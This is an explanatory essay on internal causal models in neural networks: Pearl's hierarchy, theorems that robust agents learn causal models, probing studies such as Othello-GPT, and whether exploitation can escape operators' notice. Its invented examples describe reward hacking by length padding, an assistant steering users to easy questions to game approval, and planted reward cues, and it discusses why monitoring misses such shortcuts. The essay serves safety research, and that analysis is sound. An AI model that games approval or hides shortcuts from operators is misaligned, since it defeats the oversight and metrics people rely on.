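# Internal causal models in AI systems and whether they can be exploited without operators knowing

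## What is an internal causal model, and what would count as exploiting one unnoticed?

An internal causal model is a description of causes and effects that an AI system learns in training and stores in its internal numbers, without a programmer putting it there. A causal model records which variables influence which, precisely enough to predict what happens when someone changes one of them from outside. For example, a falling barometer is associated with storms, but pushing the needle down doesn't cause rain, and a causal model has to include that difference.

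AI safety researchers care about such models for two reasons. A system with one may cope better with unfamiliar conditions. It may also achieve a good score in ways that its operators (the people who train, deploy or supervise it) never intended, and this may go unnoticed if nobody can read the model. That worry combines three claims: that trained systems contain causal models, that people cannot read them, and that systems or outsiders exploit them unnoticed. Any of these can be true while the others are false, but writers often present evidence for one as if it supported another.

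### How a network comes by rules that nobody wrote

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers choose the layout of the chain, the training examples and a measure of error. The weights start out roughly at random. A training program runs some examples through the network, measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would have reduced it, and makes those changes. It then repeats this with new examples. After enough rounds the network does its task, but nobody has written down how. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that people specify how a model learns but not what it learns.

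Chat assistants usually go through a further stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The training program then adjusts the assistant's weights so that its answers score higher with the reward model, which stands in for human judgement.

While a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, these change from one question to the next, and whatever the network works out about a particular question has to pass through them. Anyone with full access to the network can record all the activations, but they aren't labeled with what they represent.

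A probe is a way to attach a label. Suppose researchers want to know whether an assistant registers how hard a question is. They run questions of known difficulty through the network, save the activations, and train a small classifier to separate easy from hard using those alone. If the classifier succeeds on new questions, the activations encode difficulty. *Toward Transparent AI* (2022), a survey of such methods, warns that a probe may fail because it is too simple to detect the property, and may succeed by using information that the network never uses. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) adds a check on the raw input. If an equally simple classifier can read the property there, finding it in the activations reveals little about what the network has learned.

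Researchers use activation interventions to test whether a network relies on what a probe found. They change the activations partway through a run, for example from the pattern typical of hard questions to the pattern typical of easy ones, and check whether the answer changes to match. If it does, the network relies on that information.

Even that falls short of showing a causal model. Li and colleagues use "world model" for an internal map of the state of the world, and they deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. One of their examples is a network trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. That neuron doesn't encode how a refund from the seller would affect the reviewer's mood.

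### Seeing, doing and imagining

The usual formal tool for causes is the structural causal model (SCM). Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest V; one function for each variable in V; and a probability distribution over U. Each function sets its variable from that variable's direct causes, its "parents" pa, and from its background terms u, which act as a random element:

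v_i ← f_i(pa_i, u_i)

Causation runs in only one direction. Rain wets the ground, but soaking the ground with a hose produces no clouds (Lange and Kording, 2025, *Causality in the human niche*).

An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues give the example of an observer who learns only the sum and difference of two dice. If the observer sees a sum of two, both dice must show one, so the difference is zero and P(difference = 0 | sum = 2) = 1. If someone instead announces a sum of two regardless of the dice, the chance of a zero difference is still one in six, so P(difference = 0 | do(sum = 2)) = 1/6.

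A counterfactual describes how a single past case would have gone if some variable had been different. Lange and Kording describe three steps for working one out: observing the outcome, inferring from it the likely values of the background terms in that case, and rerunning the model with those values and the one variable changed.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged these questions in three levels: association (what does seeing X suggest about Y?), intervention (what happens to Y if someone sets X?) and counterfactual (what would Y have been, in this case, had X been otherwise?). Bareinboim and colleagues proved the causal hierarchy theorem, by which data from one level almost never settle the questions at the next. Here "almost never" means that an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. More data of the same kind does not help.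 Extra assumptions do, but *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) showed that statistical evidence cannot verify any assumption strong enough to lead in general from experiments to counterfactuals.

A network trained on recorded data could contain a causal model, though a good record of prediction on familiar data is poor evidence for one. Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, comes close to ruling this out, and describes virtually all current language models as provably restricted to the first level. That goes further than the theorem, which limits what data determine by themselves. A network's design and training method also influence what it learns. In addition, the text that language models learn from contains many reports of experiments. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and then receives the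 result, which is why Bareinboim and colleagues list it as machine learning's example of the second level.

### A worked example: long answers and approval

An invented example illustrates the levels. An assistant answers 1,000 questions, half easy and half hard. It gives long answers to 80% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones. Users approve 90% of answers to easy questions and 30% of answers to hard ones, regardless of length.

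| Question and answer | Number | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, long | 400 | 360 |
| Easy, short | 100 | 90 |
| Hard, long | 100 | 30 |
| Hard, short | 400 | 120 |

Users approve 390 of the 500 long answers, or 0.78, and 210 of the 500 short ones, or 0.42. This gap arises because difficulty affects both length and approval, which statisticians call confounding. Length itself has no effect on approval. If the operators make every answer long, the approval rate is half of 0.90 plus half of 0.30, or 0.60, and it is the same if they make every answer short, written do(short).

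If the log has the difficulty column, an analyst could find this out by comparing long and short answers separately among easy questions and among hard ones. That works only if there is no other hidden factor, which the analyst can't confirm from the log. Without the column, the log is also consistent with length really winning people over.

Experiments also leave open what would have happened in a particular case. Take a user who asked an easy question, got a short answer and disapproved. In the example as told, a long answer would not have pleased her either. But suppose instead that of every ten people with easy questions, eight approve either way, one approves only of long answers and one only of short ones. Approval is still 90% under both do(long) and do(short), so no experiment on averages can distinguish this case from the original. Yet this user must now be the one in ten who approves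 only of long answers, so a long answer would have won her approval.

Observing and intervening can even give opposite results. In a hypothetical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, 74% of patients who took a drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. Yet survival would be 25% if everyone took the drug and 40% if no one did. This is because doctors prescribed it mainly to patients with a symptom that only people with a natural resistance develop, and the drug helps these patients but harms the rest.

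A correlational learner given the answer-length data stores the association. It forecasts well as long as nobody interferes with what makes answers long, since 0.78 is then the right figure for long answers. If the operators impose a length limit, it wrongly forecasts a drop to 0.42. If it controlled the answers, it would pad them all and expect 0.78. A causal learner forecasts 0.60 in both cases, and its forecasts stay accurate when conditions change. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) turns this advantage into a theorem about what adaptable agents must learn.

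The causal learner's more accurate model can give it a more effective shortcut. It would leave length alone and look for something that approval does depend on, which in this example is question difficulty. If it has any influence over which questions people ask, it can steer them towards easy ones and raise approval to 0.90 without improving any answers.

Treating the effect of length as exactly zero is a simplification. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes human preference judgements as systematically confounded by length, and cites earlier work in which RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew towards long answers in the preference data. But *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that people often do want detail, so part of the correlation may be causal. *RATE* (2024) approximated do(long) by having answers rewritten longer or shorter, with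 an instruction to change nothing else, and measured the effect on reward models' scores. A single rewrite proved too crude, and the estimates shifted considerably once the method also used rewrites of the rewrites. These estimates don't show how length affects the people whose judgement the scores stand for.

### What counts as exploitation, and where it can start

Exploitation means using a learned cause-and-effect relation to reach a score or outcome by a path the operators did not intend. An assistant that explains things clearly because clear explanations win approval also uses a causal relation, but this isn't exploitation, since training was meant to produce that behaviour. A forecast that goes wrong through confounding is only an error unless somebody or something gains by it. What counts as unintended can be unclear, because operators seldom list every path they would object to.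 For example, one company might see steering users towards easy questions as cheating, and another might see it as good service.

The steering assistant is an example of exploitation by a system that plans. It needs an internal causal model in the full sense, which means it must have some representation of what leads to approval and use it to compare the predicted results of possible actions before choosing one.

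Padding doesn't require any of this. Suppose the reward model has learned to associate length with approval. The assistant's answers vary a little in length by chance, the longer ones score higher, and the training program strengthens whichever weights produced them. After many rounds, all the answers are long, although nothing in the assistant has to represent the reward model, the scores, or why longer answers score higher. Fokoué draws this as a small causal graph in which the answer affects surface features such as length, and these affect the reward model's estimate. The user's true preference is not on that path. Length therefore causes the higher score but not the approval, and the assistant has learned the relation only as a habit. The general name for this is reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture.

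Outsiders are the remaining source of exploitation. Fokoué recalls that a classifier of chest X-rays can score highly by learning that hospital watermarks go with certain diagnoses. Anyone who can add or remove the watermark can then change the diagnosis without any change in the patient's lungs. Such cues are easy to plant. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes reward models trained on data in which the same flattering phrase was placed before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones. Standard designs were substantially more sensitive to such cues than the paper's own. This was a laboratory test with no attacker, but a person who knew the phrase could raise the score of any answer by adding it, without further training or any plan on the system's part.

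### Three ways of not knowing

"Unnoticed" is as vague as "exploited". Operators keep a record of a system's outputs, its scores, and sometimes the reasoning it writes before an answer. Exploitation may go unnoticed because nobody looked at this record. For example, the padding assistant's logs may show answers growing longer each week, but nobody plotted their length. Or the company that trained the assistant plotted it, but the company that deployed it never found out. Better habits would fix both problems, neither of which involves the network's internals.

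Operators may also have looked at the record and thought it seemed normal. In the worked example, approval across long and short answers together is 0.60 both before and after the padding begins. A manager who tracks approval sees no change, while the reward model's score rises and looks like progress. Each answer also reads well enough by itself. A different behavioural test would help where further study of the same numbers would not. Operators could shorten the answers, show them to users again, and check whether approval changes.

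The hardest case is when the cause lies in internals that nobody can read. Suppose the steering assistant asks people with hard questions to rephrase them, and does so just as often as a helpful assistant would in every test the operators can devise. The outputs are the same whether the request serves to understand the question or to get rid of it, and the difference lies in the computation that produces the request. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it, and warn that deceptive behaviour may go undetected as models grow. Their warning describes a risk and does not show how many cases have occurred.

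This last situation is the only one in which the model's unreadability explains why the exploitation went unnoticed. Operators can miss a shortcut even in a fully readable system if they don't monitor it or monitor the wrong metric. So a case that surprised operators supports the stronger claim only if somebody had examined the record, had tried other behavioural tests, and still could not have found the cause without reading the network itself.

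## Must a capable system learn a causal model?

The correlational learner in the answer-length example went wrong only once conditions changed, so whether a system needs a causal model seems to depend on how much change it has to cope with. Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that copes well with a large enough set of changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

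The proof makes no assumptions about the agent's architecture or training, and uses only what the agent does under each change. It therefore covers systems that nobody designed to reason about causes, but gives no direct information about the inside of a network.

### The decision task

Richens and Everitt describe the agent's task with a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with added nodes for the agent's decision and its objective. The agent sees some of the environment's variables, makes a decision, and receives a utility. The utility is a number that depends on the decision and on some of the variables, possibly including ones the agent didn't see. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose a decision based on what it sees. Its regret, written δ, is how far the expected utility of its policy falls below that of the best possible policy.

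One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a new ward, where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment with random prescriptions, and has to prescribe well from the first day. The move to the new ward is a distribution shift, meaning that conditions differ from those in which the doctor trained, and the treatment is the intervention that caused it.

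The theorems concern shifts that Richens and Everitt call local interventions, which change a variable by a fixed rule that ignores all the other variables. For example, a local intervention may set the variable to a constant, swap true and false, or move every object in an image ten pixels to the left. Anyone can specify such a change without knowing the causal graph. A rule like "make Y depend on X" does require some knowledge of the graph, because it would create a loop if Y already causes X. The theorems also cover mixtures, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q.

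Two further conditions apply. First, the best policy must depend on the circumstances, since an agent could otherwise do well while knowing nothing about them. Second, the decision must not change any variable that in turn affects the utility. Image classification meets this condition because the label doesn't alter the picture. Richens and Everitt call such tasks "unmediated".

### What the theorems prove

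Theorem 1 applies to perfect agents. If an analyst knows the utility function and the agent's optimal policy under every mixture of local interventions, then for almost all tasks the analyst can work out the causal graph and all its probabilities for every variable that affects the utility directly or indirectly. The exceptions are finely tuned cases. For instance, if X only changes how widely Y varies, and the utility depends on Y's average, the analyst cannot detect X from the agent's decisions.

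Theorem 2 shows that if the agent's regret is at most δ under every shift, the analyst can still recover an approximate model. The errors in the model's probabilities are proportional to δ when δ is small. Theorem 3 is the converse. Anyone with the causal model can work out the best policy under every shift, and a slightly inaccurate model leads to proportionally small regret. This holds for any objective defined on the same variables, so a model that an agent learned for one purpose would serve equally well for another, including one that its operators never intended.

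The recovered model is a causal Bayesian network. It resembles an SCM, but for each variable it stores the probability of each value given that variable's direct causes, instead of a function with a random term. It can predict the results of interventions, the second of Pearl's three levels, but it isn't always enough to answer counterfactual questions.

Theorem 1 doesn't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because a record of the best decision under each intervention already contains information about interventions. Surprisingly, the analyst needs only the changes in a single decision to work out how variables affect one another, even if neither the agent nor the analyst observes those variables.

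### Reading a causal model off a doctor's choices

Richens and Everitt illustrate the proof with two hidden variables and a yes-or-no decision. The version here borrows a medical setting from their paper and adds invented numbers. Patients may have disease X, disease Y, both or neither, and nobody can observe which. A doctor decides whether to give everyone on a ward a painkiller. Its value depends on the diseases:

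| Patient has | Benefit of the painkiller minus its cost |
|---|---|
| Neither disease | −0.2 |
| X only | +0.2 |
| Y only | +0.3 |
| Both | +0.4 |

In this invented population, 30% of patients have X. X makes Y more likely, so 50% of patients with X have Y, compared with 20% of those without X. The analyst knows the table but not these percentages, and sees only the doctor's decisions.

The analyst starts with a ward where a treatment has removed X from everyone, do(X = 0). The painkiller's expected value there is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = −0.10, so the doctor withholds it. The analyst learns from this decision that the value is negative, but not how far below zero it is.

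To find out, the analyst mixes in patients who have both diseases, for whom the painkiller is worth +0.4. Let q be the share of patients from the first group. The doctor can't tell the patients apart, and the expected value across the ward is

q × (−0.10) + (1 − q) × 0.4

This is positive when q is below 0.8, zero at 0.8, and negative above it. An optimal doctor therefore gives the painkiller on every ward with q below 0.8 and withholds it on every ward with q above 0.8. Richens and Everitt find this threshold by trying many random values of q and counting how often the doctor makes each decision.

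The analyst then runs the calculation backwards. A flip at 0.8 means that the painkiller's value in the first group is −0.4 × 0.2 / 0.8 = −0.10. Only one probability of Y gives that value, namely 0.2. Three more mixtures complete the picture:

| First group | Mixed with patients who have | Decision flips at q = | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| do(X = 0) | both diseases | 0.80 | Y: 0.2 |
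| do(X = 1) | neither disease | 0.40 | Y: 0.5 |
| do(Y = 0) | both diseases | 0.83 | X: 0.3 |
| do(Y = 1) | neither disease | 0.38 | X: 0.3 |

Changing X alters how common Y is, but changing Y doesn't affect X. So the arrow runs from X to Y, and the analyst also knows every probability in the model.

A doctor who knew only correlations would fail this test. Suppose she knows exactly how often the two diseases occur together but believes that Y causes X. She would expect Y to stay at its overall rate of 29% after the treatment removed X, so she would keep giving the painkiller until q reached about 0.88. She would prescribe wrongly on every ward where q is between 0.80 and 0.88.

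However, her regret from this mistake is at most about 0.04 on those wards. If the analyst knows only that a doctor's regret never exceeds 0.04, the flip could come anywhere between 0.72 and 0.88. The recovered probability of Y could then be anything from 0.09 to 0.29, and the analyst can no longer be sure that X affects Y at all. Richens and Everitt's method therefore keeps an arrow only when the error margins can't account for it. The resulting graph has no false arrows, but it may lack some weak true ones.

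Larger graphs need more steps. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. An agent that can control an outcome despite disturbances must know how the outcome's direct causes affect it, what affects those causes, and so on through everything upstream. The proof follows the same order, starting with the variables that enter the utility directly and using the probabilities recovered for them to reach their causes.

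Richens and Everitt also tried the two-variable method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Even when they let the regret reach 30% of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions, the method found the arrow's direction in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for guessing. But they did not train these agents. Their program computed the best decision, and chose at random whenever the worse one was within the allowed regret. The simulation supports the extraction method but does not establish whether trained networks are ever this robust.

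### How much robustness the theorems assume

The theorems assume that the agent has low regret under interventions on all the environment's relevant variables, which is a strong assumption. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer shifts would still have learned part of the causal model, but they don't prove how much. Their framework also doesn't cover some changes, such as new variables appearing or a biased selection of cases.

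The theorems also don't guarantee that training will produce a causal model, and are more useful as a limit on what training can achieve. For example, a classifier's training data might record which symptoms and diseases occur together, but not which causes which. If nothing else in its data or design settles the direction of causation, no learning method can make it robust to every shift in symptoms and diseases, because the direction could be worked out from a robust classifier. Richens and Everitt conclude that adapting to new conditions involves a hidden problem of causal discovery.

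They also assume that the agent knows which shift has occurred, as the doctor knows what treatment the ward has had. This isn't much of a weakness, because an agent that does well without this information would do equally well if it received the information and ignored it. So to do well without the information, an agent must know everything it would need to know with it.

The restriction to unmediated tasks matters more for exploitation. The steering assistant's decisions affect its environment, because it raises its approval by changing which questions people ask. The same is true of most robots and game-playing systems. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proved that robust agents must have learned the causal model in these cases too. *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a self-driving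 car, which takes up space in a lane and so influences the traffic it drives through. *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) also covers series of decisions and settings with several agents.

This removes a gap, but the robustness requirement remains. Ceriscioli and Mohan's extraction algorithm also relies on "optimal policy oracles", which return the best policy for any shift the analyst asks about, and no real system can do this.

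### Agents that pursue long goals

Besides being robust to shifts, a general agent may be able to reach many different goals in an environment that stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can reliably reach many long goals must have learned a model of its environment. For such agents, this contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 argument that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world because an agent can keep consulting the world itself.

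The environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. A goal is a series of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is its number of sub-goals. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, so the agent need not be optimal.

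Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by offering the agent bets. For example, suppose a robot's gripper picks up a certain part on 30% of attempts, and its operators want to recover that figure from the robot's choices. They have the robot press a green or red button and then make 100 attempts. It meets its goal if it pressed green and at most k attempts succeed, or if it pressed red and more than k succeed. The robot can't change its success rate, so the best it can do is choose the more likely outcome. An optimal robot presses red when k is 29 and green when k is 30, which shows that its success rate is close to 30%.

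A less capable agent may switch too early or too late. If p is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The gripper goal has a depth of 201, because each attempt takes two sub-goals and the button press adds one. The error is then at most 0.046 for an optimal robot and at most 0.065 for one that achieves only half the best possible success rate. So an agent that often fails at long goals must still have accurate information about its environment. But it may know little about rare events, because the error can be large relative to a small p.

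An agent that optimizes only for the next step, however, need not represent the probabilities, even if it is optimal. Richens and colleagues proved this, and also that an analyst can learn nothing definite about the probabilities from such an agent's policy.

The method was also tested on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's condition, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. This is better evidence than the 2024 simulation because the agents learned from experience, although the environment was tiny.

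The recovered model gives the probability of each next state after each action. It therefore covers the effects of the agent's own actions, but it may omit other causal relations. Suppose the state includes a barometer needle and the weather, and both change within the same time step. The model gives the probability of each combination, which is consistent with either the weather moving the needle or the needle moving the weather. The agent can plan perfectly without this distinction, but it may go wrong if someone jams the needle. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one.

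For exploitation, the lesser kind of knowledge may be enough. The steering assistant only has to know what its own requests lead to.

### When nobody tells the agent what has changed

In all these theorems, the agent's policy receives the shift or the goal as an input, and the analyst recovers the model by varying that input. A deployed system often has to work out for itself what has changed. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an agent has to keep in memory.

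Yamin and colleagues consider two environments, or "domains", that look identical at some point where the agent has to act, but where no action is best in both. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must reach that point with different memories in each, because otherwise it would act the same way in both and be wrong in one of them. They also calculate how far apart the two sets of memories must be. This distance grows as the agent gets closer to optimal and as the penalty for the wrong action increases.

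The experiment uses a small grid called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the goal is at the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one of the two domains the up and down controls are swapped, and nobody tells the agent which domain it is in. It can find out by trying an arm and coming back.

Networks without memory reached the goal in 19% of cases, which is worse than guessing an arm and sticking to it. Networks with some form of memory reached it in 75% to 88% of cases. Yamin and colleagues then trained probes to read the domain from the activations at the fork. The probes failed for every network on the agent's first arrival, because the corridor gives no clue to the domain. Once the agent had tried an arm and returned, the probes were right at least 97% of the time for networks with memory, and no better than chance for the one without.

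A memory that identifies which of two domains the system is in falls far short of a causal model. Yamin and colleagues add the assumption that the memory also holds enough information to predict the value of each action for a range of simple test goals. They prove that an approximate model of the effects of local actions can then be decoded from the memory. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on one network's memory cut the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46% to 17%. But the assumption already supplies most of the result, because a memory that can predict how every action would turn out for every test goal is close to being a model of what actions do.

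*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) addresses the same situation, but its planner starts with a causal model and keeps a running estimate of both the current state and the shift that has occurred. This shows that a causal model is useful when the shift is unknown, but not that every successful agent must have one.

### Does the model have to be anywhere in the network?

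Richens and Everitt conclude that a robust agent's policy is "informationally equivalent" to an approximate causal model, meaning that someone with the whole policy could work out the model. The main objection to reading the theorem as a claim about what networks contain is that this equivalence doesn't imply that the agent ever works out the model itself.

Suppose a clerk replaces the doctor and follows a printed list of whether to give the painkiller in every possible ward. The clerk has zero regret, yet the list doesn't include the fact that X causes Y, or that 20% of patients without X have Y. The analyst could recover both facts by finding where the entries change. The clerk would have to do the analyst's algebra before using them for anything else, such as deciding whether to test patients for Y.

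Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They also make no claim about what the agent knows.

Older results have a similar but more severe problem. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem in 1970. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that keeps its environment as predictable as possible must follow a deterministic policy. That policy is the "model" in the theorem's famous slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. The policy could prescribe the same action in every state, in which case it would carry no information about the environment. The 2024 and 2025 theorems avoid this problem because an analyst can recover the environment's real probabilities from the policy.

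Representation theorems, such as those of Leonard Savage (1972) and of Joseph Halpern and Evan Piermont (2024), show that an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility according to some set of beliefs. The theorems assume only that the choices are consistent, so those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues point out that one might even assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts at random. Their own theorem instead assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the recovered model has to match that environment. But like the representation theorems, it shows only that the agent behaves as if it had such a model, because it concerns behaviour and not mechanism.

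There is a reasonable argument that real networks can't work like the clerk's list. Consider an environment with 20 yes-or-no variables. A local intervention can leave each variable alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap the two. That makes more than a trillion combinations, not counting mixtures. If each variable has at most two direct causes, the whole causal model needs at most 80 probabilities. A network that did well on all the combinations could hardly have stored them one by one, and something like the causal model would be the obvious way to compress them. This makes a usable internal model plausible, but it isn't part of the proof. The argument also depends on the network being robust to all those combinations. A network that had been exposed to only a few thousand could handle them with a collection of special rules.

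Richens and colleagues also argue that any sufficiently general agent must encode the world model in its activations, since its policy depends on them. This is true of the activations across all possible inputs taken together, but on any one run they only need to contain enough information to determine one decision. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained networks hold causal models in a form that researchers can find and change.

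### What it would cost to extract the model

Richens and Everitt draw an optimistic conclusion from the same equivalence. They argue that if a controller is capable and robust enough, people can always extract an interpretable causal model of the system it controls, even one they could not have built themselves. Richens and colleagues add that extracting the model requires no access to activations or weights. The extracted model also becomes more accurate as agents get better at long tasks, where the researchers expect safety problems such as reward hacking to matter most. If this worked in practice, an internal model that nobody could read directly would be much less worrying.

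The 2024 method is hard to apply. The analyst needs a list of all the relevant variables and the exact utility function. For a chat assistant, that would mean naming everything that affects whether a user approves of an answer. The analyst must also be able to impose any mixture of interventions on those variables, or describe the mixture to the agent and trust that the agent responds as it would if the interventions were real.

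The number of queries is another obstacle. The general proof recovers each variable's probabilities for every combination of the other variables' values. With 20 yes-or-no variables, doing this directly would require finding about ten million flip points, each of which takes many queries. The 2025 method needs a separate series of bets for every combination of starting state, action and next state, or as many as 2,000 series even in the 20-state test environment. Both papers leave efficient algorithms to future work.

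Checking that an agent meets the regret bound is also difficult, because operators would have to compare its decisions with the best possible ones under every shift. If they knew those best decisions, they could use Theorem 1 to recover the causal model without the agent. In practice they could only test some shifts and assume that the agent does equally well on the rest. The 2025 experiments suggest that extraction may work even if this assumption is wrong, at least in small environments, since it worked on agents that did well on average but failed at some goals.

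Even a perfect extraction would not reveal the agent's reasons. Richens and colleagues say that their method recovers the environment's true dynamics, not the subjective model that the agent uses to choose its actions. They can recover something closer to the subjective model only by assuming from the start that the agent has one and acts almost consistently with it. In the case of the steering assistant, operators might learn from its choices that asking people to rephrase hard questions raises approval, but not whether the assistant asks for that reason.

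## Do trained networks contain causal models?

Researchers mostly study this question in small artificial worlds. They write the rules of the world, train a network on data from it, and use probes and activation interventions to check whether anything inside the network corresponds to the rules. In several experiments they found something that did, and editing it changed the network's output in the way the rules predict. But the worlds were simple, what the researchers found was sometimes less than a causal model, and one apparent discovery did not hold once the researchers added proper controls.

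### A board that the network never saw

The best-known of these experiments is Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues published in 2023. In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. The network is a transformer, the design behind current language models, with about 25 million weights. It learned from 20 million games in which, according to *From States to Dynamics* (2026), a program picked every move at random from the legal ones. Its only task was to predict the next move from the moves so far. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) stresses that the network never received the rules or saw the board.

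The network reliably produced legal moves. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two ways it could have done this: by learning surface statistics about which moves tend to follow which, or by tracking the board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues found that probes could read the state of the board from the activations, and that editing the activations to represent a different board changed the predicted moves to match. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed later in 2023 that linear probes are enough to read the board. A linear probe only takes a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so it can do little computation of its own.

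Nanda and colleagues could also read from the activations which discs each move had flipped. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises this and later work as evidence that the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to compute the legal moves.

The finding has held up in other networks. Even a single-layer transformer develops a linear representation of the board, though the representation is stronger in deeper ones. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

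A network may represent the board partly because this helps it predict later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) compared ordinary training with a "myopic" version, which does not train the activations at each move to help with later predictions. The myopic network represented the board much more weakly. However, it also trained less stably and never predicted moves as well as the ordinary one, so its board representation may have been weaker just because it was a worse network overall.

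Othello-GPT's internal board is a world model but not a causal one, because it records where the discs are and not what would change them. The step that updates the board is closer to a causal model, since it has to work out how each move changes the discs. Still, Othello-GPT is a poor test of whether a network can separate causes from correlations. A program picked the training moves at random, so no hidden factor, such as a player's strategy, influenced both a move and what came after it. A network that learned only correlations would therefore make the same predictions as one that learned causes.

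Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, avoided this by studying a network trained on games that people had played to win. They treated each move as a variable and derived a causal graph of the game from the network's last layer of attention. Attention is the part of a transformer that sets how much each earlier item in a sequence contributes to the processing of a later one. In one example, Black's first move turns over a disc that makes Black's second move possible, and the graph has an arrow from the first to the second. There is no arrow between Black's first move and White's move in between, which doesn't depend on it.

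Rohekar and colleagues then gave the network sequences of random legal moves, which were unlike its training games. The network was more likely to continue with a legal move when its attention encoded a graph with high confidence. A simpler explanation for this correlation is that a sequence the network had not learned to process could lead to both vague attention and illegal moves. As Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge, the attention only supports Pearl's first level, association. The graph's arrows come from further assumptions, such as the assumption that every statistical independence in the data reflects the causal graph.

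### 59,049 causal models in one network

The most direct evidence comes from Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, who trained a transformer on text about structural causal models. Each of these SCMs has four variables, and each variable is a weighted sum of the earlier ones:

V_j = U_j + w_jj + Σ w_ij V_i (summing over all i < j)

Here w_ij is the strength of V_i's effect on V_j, w_jj is a constant, and U_j is a small random term. Each of the ten weights can be −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 different SCMs.

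The training text was in a made-up language and contained two kinds of strings. Each string began with a four-letter code for one of the SCMs. A data string listed up to two interventions and the noisy values that the four variables then took. An inference string listed one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual answers. The text included many strings of both kinds for most of the SCMs, but for 1,000 SCMs it included only data strings.

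Answering a counterfactual query requires both the causal weights and the observed values. For example, suppose an SCM has w_12 = 1 and w_22 = 0, so that V_2 = U_2 + V_1, and someone observes V_1 = 0.8 and V_2 = 1.1. The random term U_2 must then have been 0.3, so if V_1 had been 2, V_2 would have been 2.3. A system that used the weights but not the observation would answer 2.0, and one that treated V_1 as having no effect on V_2 would answer 1.1.

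The network's mean error was 0.016 on the 1,000 SCMs for which it had never seen a counterfactual answer. This is nearly exact, since the text records numbers in steps of 0.1. Always giving the average answer would have given a mean error of 2.237. The network did no better on the SCMs for which it had seen both kinds of strings, with an error of 0.017. These figures come from a short conference abstract that preceded a full NeurIPS paper of the same title.

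The network can't have memorised the answers for those 1,000 SCMs. It must have learned these SCMs' weights from the data strings and combined them with a general method of counterfactual inference learned from the other SCMs. Butkus and Kriegeskorte present this as a reply to Pearl, who argued in 2018 that networks trained to predict passive observations can only master associations. The network only read its training text, but that text described interventions and counterfactuals, so the result is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem.

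However, the task was easier than causal discovery usually is. In every SCM, causes have lower numbers than their effects, so the network never had to work out the direction of any arrow. With this order fixed and no hidden common causes, ordinary regression on observational data alone would recover all the weights. So the experiment shows that training on prediction can produce a usable causal model, but it doesn't test the hardest part of finding one.

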